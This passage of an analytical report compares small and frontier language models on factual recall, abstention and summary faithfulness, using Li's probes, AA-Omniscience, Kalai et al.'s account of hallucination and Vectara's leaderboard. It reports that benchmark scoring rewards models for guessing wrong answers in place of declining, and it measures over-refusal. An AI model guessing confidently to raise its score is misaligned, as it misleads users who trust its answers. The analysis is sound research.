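The difference in recall between a 9-billion and a 1,000-billion-parameter model follows from b₁:

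0.149 × log₁₀(1,000 / 9) = 0.149 × 2.05 ≈ 0.305

That is about 30 points. Real models agree with it: Qwen3.5 9B scored 44.1 and Kimi K2.5, with about 1,000 billion parameters, scored 74.2.

At 0.13 points a month, small models would need roughly 235 months, or almost 20 years, to gain 30 points. They would need about 93 months at the top of the interval and two years under the Densing Law. These figures illustrate the scale of the gap and are not a forecast, because the slope may be zero, developers may find new ways to store facts, and larger models will also improve in the meantime.

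Small models also lag much longer here than on ordinary benchmarks, where they trail by six to twelve months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 68.6 on Li's questions, and even the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2. No open model in the study with up to 35 billion parameters reached either score. The best, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 54.8 about three years after GPT-4 came out.

### Successive small models on the same questions

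An average slope can hide differences between families, so the table compares small models from one generation to the next. The last column gives the size at which Li's line predicts the model's score. If that size is larger than the model's real size, the model scores higher than is typical for its size.

| Family | Model | Released | Score | Size implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 37.6 | 7B |
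| Llama | Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 43.8 | 17B |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 39.2 | 9B |
| Phi | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | April 2024 | 28.9 | 2B |
| Phi | Phi-4, 15B | December 2024 | 43.2 | 16B |
| Gemma | Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 42.8 | 15B |
| Gemma | Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 46.5 | 25B |
| Gemma | Gemma 4 31B | Spring 2026 | 47.0 | 27B |
| Qwen | Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 34.4 | 4B |
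| Qwen | Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 42.2 | 14B |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 44.1 | 18B |
| Qwen | Qwen3 32B | April 2025 | 46.6 | 26B |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5 27B | March 2026 | 51.8 | 55B |

Llama's score fell, while Gemma's rose slightly. Phi-4 scored 14 points higher than Phi-3-mini, but it is four times as large, and the extra size accounts for about 9 of those points.

The exception is Qwen, whose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gained almost 10 points in 18 months. Qwen3.5 27B beat the larger Qwen3 32B by 5 points. Among the mixture-of-experts models, the score rose from 44.8 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 54.8 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has only slightly more parameters. Li tested Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in reasoning mode, but not Qwen2.5. That difference may explain some of the rise from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but it doesn't affect the comparison between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

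Normal scatter can make a single model's implied size twice its real size, but chance is a less likely explanation when three small Qwen3.5 models all reach that ratio. Earlier small models may have been below their storage limit, in which case training on more text, or on text that repeats rare facts more often, could raise recall until they reached it. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model shows no such advantage, and its implied size is slightly below its real size.

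Frontier models improved over the same period. GPT-4 (2023) scored 68.6, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 77.2, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 82.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher, but its result is inflated because it helped to define the sixth tier. The same-date gap for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters grew from 31 points, between Mistral 7B and GPT-4, to 38.5, between Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-5.5. The gap grew less for models of 27 billion parameters, from 29 points between Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 to 31 points between Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5.5 in 2026.

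Scores for OpenAI's closed small models have not risen steadily either. GPT-4o mini scored 55.4, GPT-5 mini 55.5, and GPT-5.4 mini 64.4. The nano models' scores fell, from 53.6 for GPT-4.1 nano to 45.9 for GPT-5 nano and 40.0 for GPT-5.4 nano. This may be because the newer nano models are smaller.

Li's data end in June 2026, so they do not cover Qwen4 and its separate table of word sequences.

### Refusals count as ignorance

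Because a refusal earns nothing, a cautious model scores lower than one with the same knowledge that guesses more often. The effect can be very large. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1. On fifth-tier questions, the refusal rate rose from 15 per cent to 85 per cent between the two models. Anthropic's model probably did not lose that much knowledge in one generation, although the scores cannot prove this.

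Refusals also explain much of the change in scores among small models. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers on the fourth tier fell from 36 to 26 per cent, but wrong answers fell from 35 to 12 per cent. The newer model's lower score is poor evidence that it knows less, because it attempted far fewer questions and got about two-thirds of them right, compared with half for the older model.

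Gemma changed in the opposite direction. Gemma 3 27B scored 3.7 points higher than Gemma 2 27B, and about 3 of those points came from the three hardest tiers of questions. Gemma 2 declined to answer most of these, while Gemma 3 answered nearly all of them and got around nine in ten wrong. Some of its extra correct answers are probably lucky guesses.

The Qwen gains are stronger evidence of improved recall. On the fourth tier, Qwen3-30B-A3B got 33 per cent right and 48 per cent wrong, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B got 55 per cent right and 44 per cent wrong. The newer model answered almost every question, which helps its score, but it also made slightly fewer errors, whereas guessing more often would by itself have led to more.

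The main weakness of the flat time slope is that Li's equation accounts for reasoning mode and model design but not for how often each model refuses. If newer models refuse more often, the refusals could hide real gains in knowledge. Among the small models, Llama came to refuse more often, while Gemma and Qwen came to refuse less. Fewer refusals would raise the slope, so they cannot be hiding an improvement in Gemma or Qwen.

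Refusals also make frontier models look less knowledgeable than they are. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 61.9, compared with 73.5 for Opus 4.6. When a small model always guesses and a frontier model often declines to answer, the gap between their scores probably understates the difference in stored knowledge.

### The criticism and the revision

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of closed models. Those estimates attracted attention, and two outside researchers reran the code. They found that the scoring did not match the text and that many questions in the harder tiers were ambiguous.

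The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that got 10 questions right and 90 wrong in a tier of 100 would score −0.8. The text said such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess wrongly most often, and it flattened the line relating size to score. On a flatter line, a given frontier score corresponds to a much larger model. With the one-point penalty, GPT-5.5's estimated size is 4.9 trillion parameters if negative scores are raised to zero and 1.5 trillion if they are not.

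Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The July 2026 revision of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* drops the penalty, which makes the dispute over negative scores irrelevant, and removes the 89 flagged questions. It now estimates GPT-5.5's size at 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Only a couple of open models have a trillion parameters or more, so the line is fitted to little data at that end.

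The time slope remains nearly flat in the revision, because it depends on comparing open models whose sizes are public. It changed from −0.10 points a month in the first version to +0.13. The critics refitted it with separate terms for each developer and each model family, and without the open models that had defined the tiers. In every refit it stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, less than a third of the Densing prediction.

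That outside check matters more because an AI coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's spoken direction. But Li asked each question only once, and 43 per cent of the questions in the three hardest tiers concern computer scientists. Facts about them may not be typical of obscure facts in general.

### Knowledge on multiple-choice tests

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested 16 open models of roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters on 24 existing benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into those that mainly require knowledge, such as medical exams and music trivia, and those that mainly require reasoning, such as competition mathematics, then averaged each model's scores in each group.

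Within a model family, larger models outscored smaller ones more consistently on knowledge than on reasoning. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size to 27 billion parameters improved knowledge substantially but reasoning only modestly. This fits Li's finding that size matters most for facts, although Wang and colleagues point out that models of different sizes also differ in their training.

Their knowledge tests are easier than free recall because the model only has to recognise the right answer in a list or reply yes or no. The researchers showed how much the list helps by testing six models on one science and one mathematics benchmark. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer, accuracy typically fell by 35 points. When they added "none of the above" as one more wrong option, it fell by about 1 point.

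Wang and colleagues also report that Gemma 3 models consistently beat earlier Gemma versions on both knowledge and reasoning. That would be evidence against a fixed limit on facts, but their individual scores only partly support this claim. Three of their ten knowledge scores come from HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented content and is a doubtful measure of recall. The averages below cover the other seven scores, with ordinary prompting.

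| Model | Released | Average on seven knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | February 2024 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | March 2025 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 76.2 |

Gemma's factual recall improved far more between its first and second generations than 2 billion extra parameters would explain, but then it stalled. Gemma 3 12B has a third more parameters than Gemma 2 9B but scores almost the same, or lower if HaluEval is included. Gemma's reasoning kept improving, and its score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 49 to 84.

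Llama's score barely changed, while Qwen's rose 8 points in seven months at nearly the same model size. Qwen3 8B also scored higher than Qwen2.5 14B, which averages 74.5. Qwen's small models improved on Li's questions too, which are not multiple-choice, so the gain is unlikely to come only from getting better at multiple-choice tests.

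## Wrong answers given where the model could have said it does not know

Li's recall test scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. But a person who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer usually looks as convincing as a right one. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis published a test that counts the two separately. Small models lag much further behind frontier models on it than on ordinary benchmarks, although only part of the difference comes from guessing.

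### Six thousand questions and three scores

The *AA-Omniscience* test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) consists of short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A reply such as "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

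The model has no search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, and they state that declining is better than answering wrongly. A model that guesses on this test is therefore not following its instructions.

Artificial Analysis reports three scores:

- *Accuracy* is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The *wrong-when-unsure rate* is the number of wrong answers as a percentage of all responses that were not correct. Artificial Analysis calls it the hallucination rate.
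- The *index* is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and refusals and partly correct answers count as zero.

The first two scores determine the third. If A is the accuracy and H the wrong-when-unsure rate, both as fractions, then:

index = 100 × [A − H × (1 − A)]

Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 80 per cent. It answers 64 of the other 80 questions wrongly, so its index is 20 − 64 = −44. Replacing one of those wrong answers with a refusal adds 1 point, and replacing it with a right answer adds 2.

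The wrong-when-unsure rate scores a false date the same whether the model was confident in it or picked it at random, so despite its name, the rate does not measure how unsure the model was.

The index can also mislead unless it is read alongside accuracy. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, a weakness they acknowledge. In the March 2026 results, Gemma 3 270M, which has only 0.27 billion parameters, got fewer than 1 per cent of the questions right but scored −31 on the index, about 11 points above Qwen3.5 27B, which got 21 per cent right.

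All the scores are also lower than they would be on everyday questions, because the researchers selected questions that frontier models found difficult.

### One size across one generation

Qwen3 4B 2507 and Qwen3.5 4B have the same number of parameters and come from successive generations. The counts below are calculated from the percentages for their reasoning modes in the 4 March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

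| | Qwen3 4B 2507 | Qwen3.5 4B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 759 | 767 | +8 |
| Wrong answers | 4,408 | 4,173 | −235 |
| Declined or partly correct | 833 | 1,060 | +227 |
| Accuracy | 12.7% | 12.8% | +0.1 |
| Wrong-when-unsure rate | 84% | 80% | −4 |
| Index | −61 | −57 | +4 |

The index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by 60. Almost all of the gain comes from abstention, since the 235 fewer wrong answers add 3.9 points and the eight extra correct answers add 0.1. The gain is small but probably real, because scores hardly varied for the models that Jackson and colleagues tested ten times.

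Artificial Analysis reports that the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 18 to 27 over the same generation. The model became much more capable without learning more of these facts, and it still gave more than five wrong answers for every right one.

Larger Qwen models improved more, but mainly through better recall. From Qwen3 32B to Qwen3.5 27B, accuracy rose from 17.3 to 21.0 per cent and the index rose from −51 to −42, while the wrong-when-unsure rate fell only from 82 to 80 per cent. If that rate had not fallen, better recall alone would have added nearly 7 of the 8.5 points gained on the index. Among the mixture-of-experts models, the index also rose, from −57 for Qwen3-30B-A3B 2507 to −46 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and about three-quarters of the gain came from recall. These results agree with Li's, in which Qwen was the only family whose small models clearly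 learned more facts.

In one comparison, however, the AA-Omniscience score fell, from −52 for Qwen3 VL 8B to −56 for Qwen3.5 9B, which Artificial Analysis treats as its successor, even though the Intelligence Index rose from 17 to 32. The older model's accuracy of 20 per cent is suspiciously high, because the 32-billion-parameter version scored only 17 per cent, so the fall may be an oddity of that one model.

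Gemma improved the most. Gemma 3 27B scored −66, with a wrong-when-unsure rate of 90 per cent, and Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Li found almost no difference in recall between the two models, which suggests that Gemma 4 gained mainly by declining to answer more often. Gemma 4 also used a reasoning mode, which Gemma 3 lacked.

The next table compares several generations. The last column is the percentage of correct answers among the questions the model tried to answer, which shows how far a user could trust the answers it gave.

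| Model | Year | Accuracy | Wrong-when-unsure rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Index | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8% | 42% | 38 | −30 | 17% |
| Phi-4, 15B | 2024 | 13% | 81% | 70 | −57 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 12% | 90% | 78 | −66 | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2025 | 15% | 75% | 64 | −49 | 19% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 17% | 82% | 68 | −51 | 20% |
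| Qwen3.5 9B | 2026 | 15% | 82% | 70 | −56 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2026 | 21% | 80% | 63 | −42 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22 | 33 | 71% |

Of the small models in the table, the oldest has the lowest wrong-when-unsure rate and the highest index. Newer small models do not generally abstain more, and a new version can abstain less than the one it replaces. Alibaba's July 2025 update to Qwen3-30B-A3B left its accuracy in reasoning mode at 16 per cent but raised its wrong-when-unsure rate from 80 to 87 per cent.

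### Small models that match GPT-5

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis compared two small models with versions of GPT-5 that had the same Intelligence Index score. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort both scored 42, and Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5 at low effort both scored 39. On AA-Omniscience, however, the small models scored −42 and −45, respectively, while both versions of GPT-5 scored −10.

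Artificial Analysis attributed the difference to weaker knowledge and weaker "hallucination avoidance". For Qwen, the component scores support only the first explanation:

| | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5 (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 42 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| Wrong-when-unsure rate | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 63 | 49 |
| Index | −42 | −10 |

When GPT-5 and Qwen did not produce the right answer, they were equally likely to give a wrong one rather than decline. Qwen made more errors because it knew fewer answers and so had more opportunities to guess, which accounts for the whole 32-point difference. A user would still see more false statements from the small model, but teaching it to decline at GPT-5's rate when it lacks the right answer would not help, because it already does.

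GPT-5 was not a cautious model, though, and by April it was no longer at the frontier.

### The gap to the best frontier model

When Artificial Analysis launched the test on 16 November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released two days after the launch, scored 16. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reached 33 and still led on 24 April 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*).

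| Size | Small model in late 2025 | Gap to Gemini 3 Pro | Small model in spring 2026 | Gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Qwen3 4B 2507, −61 | 77 | Qwen3.5 4B, −57 | 90 |
| 27–32B | Qwen3 32B, −51 | 67 | Qwen3.5 27B, −42 | 75 |

The same-date gap widened at both sizes, by 13 and 8 points, even though the small models improved. It widened by 24 and 19 points when measured from Claude 4.1 Opus instead. The gap also widened when Qwen was replaced with Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest index of any small Llama, Phi, Gemma or Qwen model on the March list. Llama's score was the same at both dates, so its gap grew by the 17 points that the frontier gained.

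The frontier's gain came from abstaining more often, not from better recall. Gemini 3 Pro answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55.3 per cent correctly. But the share of the remaining questions that Google's model answered wrongly fell from 91 to 50 per cent. This cut its wrong answers from 40 to 22 per 100 questions and raised its score by 17 points in one generation. Abstention widened the gap between small and frontier models, although it should depend less on size than any other part of this test.

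Recall still accounts for most of the gap itself. If Qwen3.5 27B had Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong-when-unsure rate and kept its own accuracy, it would score:

21.0 − 0.499 × 79.0 ≈ −18

Giving Qwen the frontier model's abstention rate would remove 24 points of the 75-point gap. Giving it the frontier model's accuracy first would leave only 13 points for abstention to explain. In either order, at least two-thirds of the gap comes from facts that the small model does not have.

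Frontier scores have continued to rise. In the 5 September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. A small model would have needed a score of −31 just to keep the gap at 75 points.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 and has a wrong-when-unsure rate of 11 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4 per cent.

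The newest small models' scores on version 1.1 cannot safely be inferred from their general ability, because Qwen3.5 27B was level with GPT-5 on general ability but 32 points behind it on AA-Omniscience. In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a result that astonished Willison (2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini have since taken the top two places among small open models in Artificial Analysis' ranking by general ability, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*.

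### Why models guess

OpenAI researchers gave the best-known explanation of guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The explanation has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. The model has little chance of learning a birthday that appears only once in the text, but it has learned very well what a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting errors. For example, if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to models that answer according to the probabilities they learned, and a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

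The second stage of training should teach the model to say when it does not know. But developers judge their progress by benchmarks that score a wrong answer no lower than "I don't know", so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is 1 per cent. Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who picks the training method with the best benchmark scores will tend to pick one that produces a model that guesses.

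They proposed a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. If a model should answer only when it is more than t sure, a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75 per cent the penalty is 3 points, and for 90 per cent it is 9. AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent. The best policy is then to answer whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, and a model that followed it could not score far below zero. Scores of −42 or −57 mean a model answers many questions on which it has little chance of being right.

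The current version of the Intelligence Index gives 10 per cent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5 per cent to a low rate of wrong answers when the model is unsure. Guessing can now lower a model's place in a general ranking, which gives developers of small models a reason to train their models not to guess.

### Evidence that abstention depends on training

If small models guessed because they were small, larger models in the same family would guess less. The wrong-when-unsure rates often run the other way:

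| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 42% | 70B: 75% | 405B: 51% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B: 80% | 27B: 80% | 397B: 89% |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26% | Sonnet: 47% | Opus: 60% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | nano: 56% | mini: 54% | GPT-5: 82% |

Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose their models' sizes, so the last two rows show only the order of size within each family. Gemma 3 is an exception because its smaller model has the higher rate, 99 per cent at 4 billion parameters against 90 per cent at 27 billion. Thinking Machines' much larger models fit the table's pattern. Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, is less accurate than the full Inkling (31 against 40 per cent) but has a lower wrong-when-unsure rate (57 against 63 per cent), according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

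OpenAI has suggested that abstaining might even be easier for a small model. A model that understands no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that understands a little has to assess whether it can answer correctly.

In September 2026, two small models had the lowest rates, MiniCPM5-1B with 1 per cent and G9v3-3B with 12 per cent. G9v3-39A5B was third with 13 per cent, but its 39 billion parameters are slightly too many for it to count as small here. A model can achieve a low rate by answering almost nothing, which may be how MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, reached 1 per cent. But G9v3-39A5B is also capable. It scores 257 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, just above Gemma 4 31B with 254, so a model of roughly this size can have general ability without guessing often.

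Results in Li's test also differed by developer. On obscure questions, smaller Gemma models gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer 89 to 97 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini did so 98 to 99 per cent of the time. For GPT-5 mini and nano, the figure was only 3 to 4 per cent, so OpenAI's closed small models almost stopped guessing within one generation. This is another possible explanation for the nano models' falling recall scores, since refusals earn no points on those tests.

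The drop was much smaller on AA-Omniscience, where the rate fell from 82 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 54 per cent for GPT-5 mini at high effort. Perhaps a model can more easily detect that it lacks information about a village than about a technical detail in a field its training data covers well. The rate also depends on reasoning effort. For GPT-5 mini, it was 88 per cent at minimal effort, 42 per cent at medium and 54 per cent at high. These settings change how long the model reasons but not how many parameters it has, so the number of parameters alone does not determine how often a model guesses.

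OpenAI published a direct comparison of GPT-5-thinking-mini, the reasoning version of GPT-5 mini, with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |

The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy, but the newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers. When it did answer, the newer model was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. AA-Omniscience shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. GPT-5 mini's accuracy there is 24.0 per cent, against 24.6 for o4-mini, but its index is higher, at −17 compared with −36.

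None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of training, because OpenAI changed more than one thing between generations and does not disclose its models' sizes. Open models help in part because their sizes are public. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 are close in size, but their wrong-when-unsure rates are 42, 82 and 61 per cent respectively.

### How Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline

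Microsoft described one way to teach abstention in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin and colleagues, 2024). The difficulty is that the right response depends on what a particular model knows. If developers train a model to state facts it has not stored, they teach it to invent answers. If they train it to decline questions it could answer, they waste its knowledge. Microsoft's method therefore began by finding out what Phi-4 knew:

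1. The researchers took a set of trivia questions and ran the model several times on each, to estimate how often it was right.
2. They used GPT-4o to write a correct answer and a refusal for each question. GPT-4o also wrote bogus versions of the questions, which had no true answer, and refusals for those.
3. They trained Phi-4 on examples. Where it was usually right, the example showed the correct answer. Where it was usually wrong, the example showed a refusal. For bogus questions, the example was always a refusal.
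4. They then trained it on pairs of responses, one better than the other. A correct answer ranked above a refusal if the model sometimes got the question right, and a refusal ranked above a wrong answer if it sometimes got the question wrong.

As training went on, Phi-4 left more of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. Its official score fell to 3.0, compared with 7.6 for the older Phi-3 model of about the same size. Microsoft's researchers still considered the new behaviour better, but anyone comparing the two models by their SimpleQA scores would conclude that Phi-4 was less reliable.

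Phi-4's habit of declining questions it could not answer did not carry over well to AA-Omniscience, where its wrong-when-unsure rate is 81 per cent, about the same as that of Qwen models. The training questions were trivia, while those in AA-Omniscience come from law, medicine and engineering. Phi-4 may have learned to decline one type of question rather than to recognise when it cannot answer. If so, developers would have to train a model on many more subjects for the habit to become general. They could also train a small model to state its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer.

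### What abstention costs the user

A model that declines more often will sometimes withhold an answer it would have got right. How many correct answers it loses this way depends on which questions it declines.

In the SimpleQA comparison, most of GPT-5-thinking-mini's additional refusals were on questions it would have got wrong, assuming that it and o4-mini know about the same number of facts. It declined 51 more questions than o4-mini but had only 2 fewer correct answers. If o4-mini had declined another 51 of the 99 questions it answered at random, it would have lost about 12 of its 24 correct answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about 25 fewer wrong answers for each correct answer lost.

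The trade-off was worse between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where wrong answers on Li's fourth-tier questions fell by only about 2 for each correct answer lost. On AA-Omniscience, Llama 3.1 8B answers fewer than half of the questions and gets only 17 per cent of those right, hardly more than Phi-4, which answers most of the questions. Because of its low wrong-when-unsure rate, users see fewer false statements from Llama 3.1 8B than from Phi-4, but they have little more reason to believe the answers it does give.

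Whether a trade is worth making also depends on how much harm an error does, which is less for a quiz player than for a nurse checking a dose. Dividing a model's correct answers by its wrong ones gives the break-even ratio of the loss from a wrong answer to the gain from a right one. For Qwen3.5 27B on these questions, the ratio is 21 / 63, or one-third, so someone who loses more than a third as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would do better not to ask it. The ratio is about two-thirds for GPT-5 mini at medium effort, although its accuracy is only 1 point higher than Qwen's, and about 2.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

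A refusal is most useful when the answer can be looked up elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but a low wrong-when-unsure rate may suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool. People who run a small model offline may have no such tool. If their model declined every question it was likely to get wrong, it would leave most questions this difficult unanswered.

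## Keeping to the content of a supplied document

People often give a model a contract, the minutes of a meeting or a news story and ask for a summary. This requires hardly any stored knowledge, so if limited storage is the main reason small models are less reliable, they should do much better at it than at recall. They do on the best-known test, where in March 2026 Phi-4 added unsupported material to its summaries about a third as often as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the program that scores this test makes many mistakes, and on a more accurate test most models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters do much worse than frontier models.

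### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's own documents, launched its *Hallucination Leaderboard* in November 2023. The company gave each model about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, with a fixed instruction to summarise each passage concisely using only that passage. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Vectara, report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that half of the documents have fewer than about 217 words.

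A second model, the detector, then compares each summary with its document and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 means that the summary contains something the document does not support. Two of the resulting figures matter here:

- The *flag rate* is the percentage of summaries that the detector marks as unfaithful. Vectara calls it the hallucination rate.
- The *answer rate* is the percentage of documents that the model summarised at all. Refusals do not count towards the flag rate.

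Neither figure measures how good the summaries are. Vectara acknowledges that a program that only copied sentences from each document would get a perfect score.

### Small models on the original documents

The table uses the August 2025 listing, in which Vectara scored all the models with the same detector. It compares each small model with OpenAI's leading non-reasoning model and a leading Anthropic model. The scores for Mistral 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are for later revisions of those models.

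| Date | Small model | Flag rate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gap to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | GPT-4, 1.8% | Claude 2, 17.4% | 9.5 |
| Autumn 2023 | Mistral 7B | 9.5% | GPT-4, 1.8% | Claude 2, 17.4% | 7.7 |
| December 2023 | Phi-2, 2.7B | 6.7% | GPT-4, 1.8% | Claude 2, 17.4% | 4.9 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 7.4% | GPT-4 Turbo, 1.7% | Claude 3 Opus, 10.1% | 5.7 |
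| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4% | GPT-4o, 1.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4, 15B | 4.7% | GPT-4o, 1.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6% | 3.2 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 1B | 5.3% | GPT-4.5, 1.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.4% | 4.1 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 12B | 2.8% | GPT-4.5, 1.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.4% | 1.6 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 8B | 3.0% | GPT-4.5, 1.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4.4% | 1.8 |

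The gap in the rate of flagged summaries between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's models of the same date shrank from 9.5 points to 1.8. Llama 2 7B had about six times as many flagged summaries as GPT-4, but Qwen3 8B had only two and a half times as many as GPT-4.5. On science questions, however, the ratio of small models' errors to frontier models' errors grew over roughly the same period.

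Anthropic's Claude 2 had a higher flag rate than Llama 2 7B, so a small model was ahead of one frontier model from the start. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that was at the frontier in April 2025, had a rate of 6.8 per cent, more than twice that of Qwen3 8B. Frontier models differ so much on this test that the gap between small and frontier models depends largely on which frontier model is used.

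The smallest models improved most. The flag rate fell from 25.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3.7 per cent for Qwen3 0.6B, which came out seven months later. Between the same two generations, the rate for Qwen's 7-to-8-billion-parameter models went from 2.8 to 3.0 per cent, a difference of about two summaries. Vectara ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off, so extra reasoning steps do not explain the improvement at the smallest size.

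Further training can also make a model more faithful without changing its size. Intel built Neural Chat 7B on Mistral 7B, and its flag rate is 2.6 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for Mistral's own version. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* used Neural Chat's low rate to argue that size does not necessarily determine how often a model hallucinates.

OpenAI's closed small models became less reliable relative to its larger ones. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 both had a flag rate of 2.0 per cent. One generation later, the rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-5 nano and 1.4 per cent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

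### Shorter summaries

A longer summary has more room for unsupported statements. Llama 2 7B's summaries averaged 120 words and Gemma 3 1B's averaged 58, so length alone may explain part of the difference between their flag rates. Dividing the number of flagged summaries by the number of words written roughly corrects for this.

| Model | Average words | Flag rate | Flagged summaries per 10,000 words |
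|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 120 | 11.3% | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80 | 7.4% | 9.3 |
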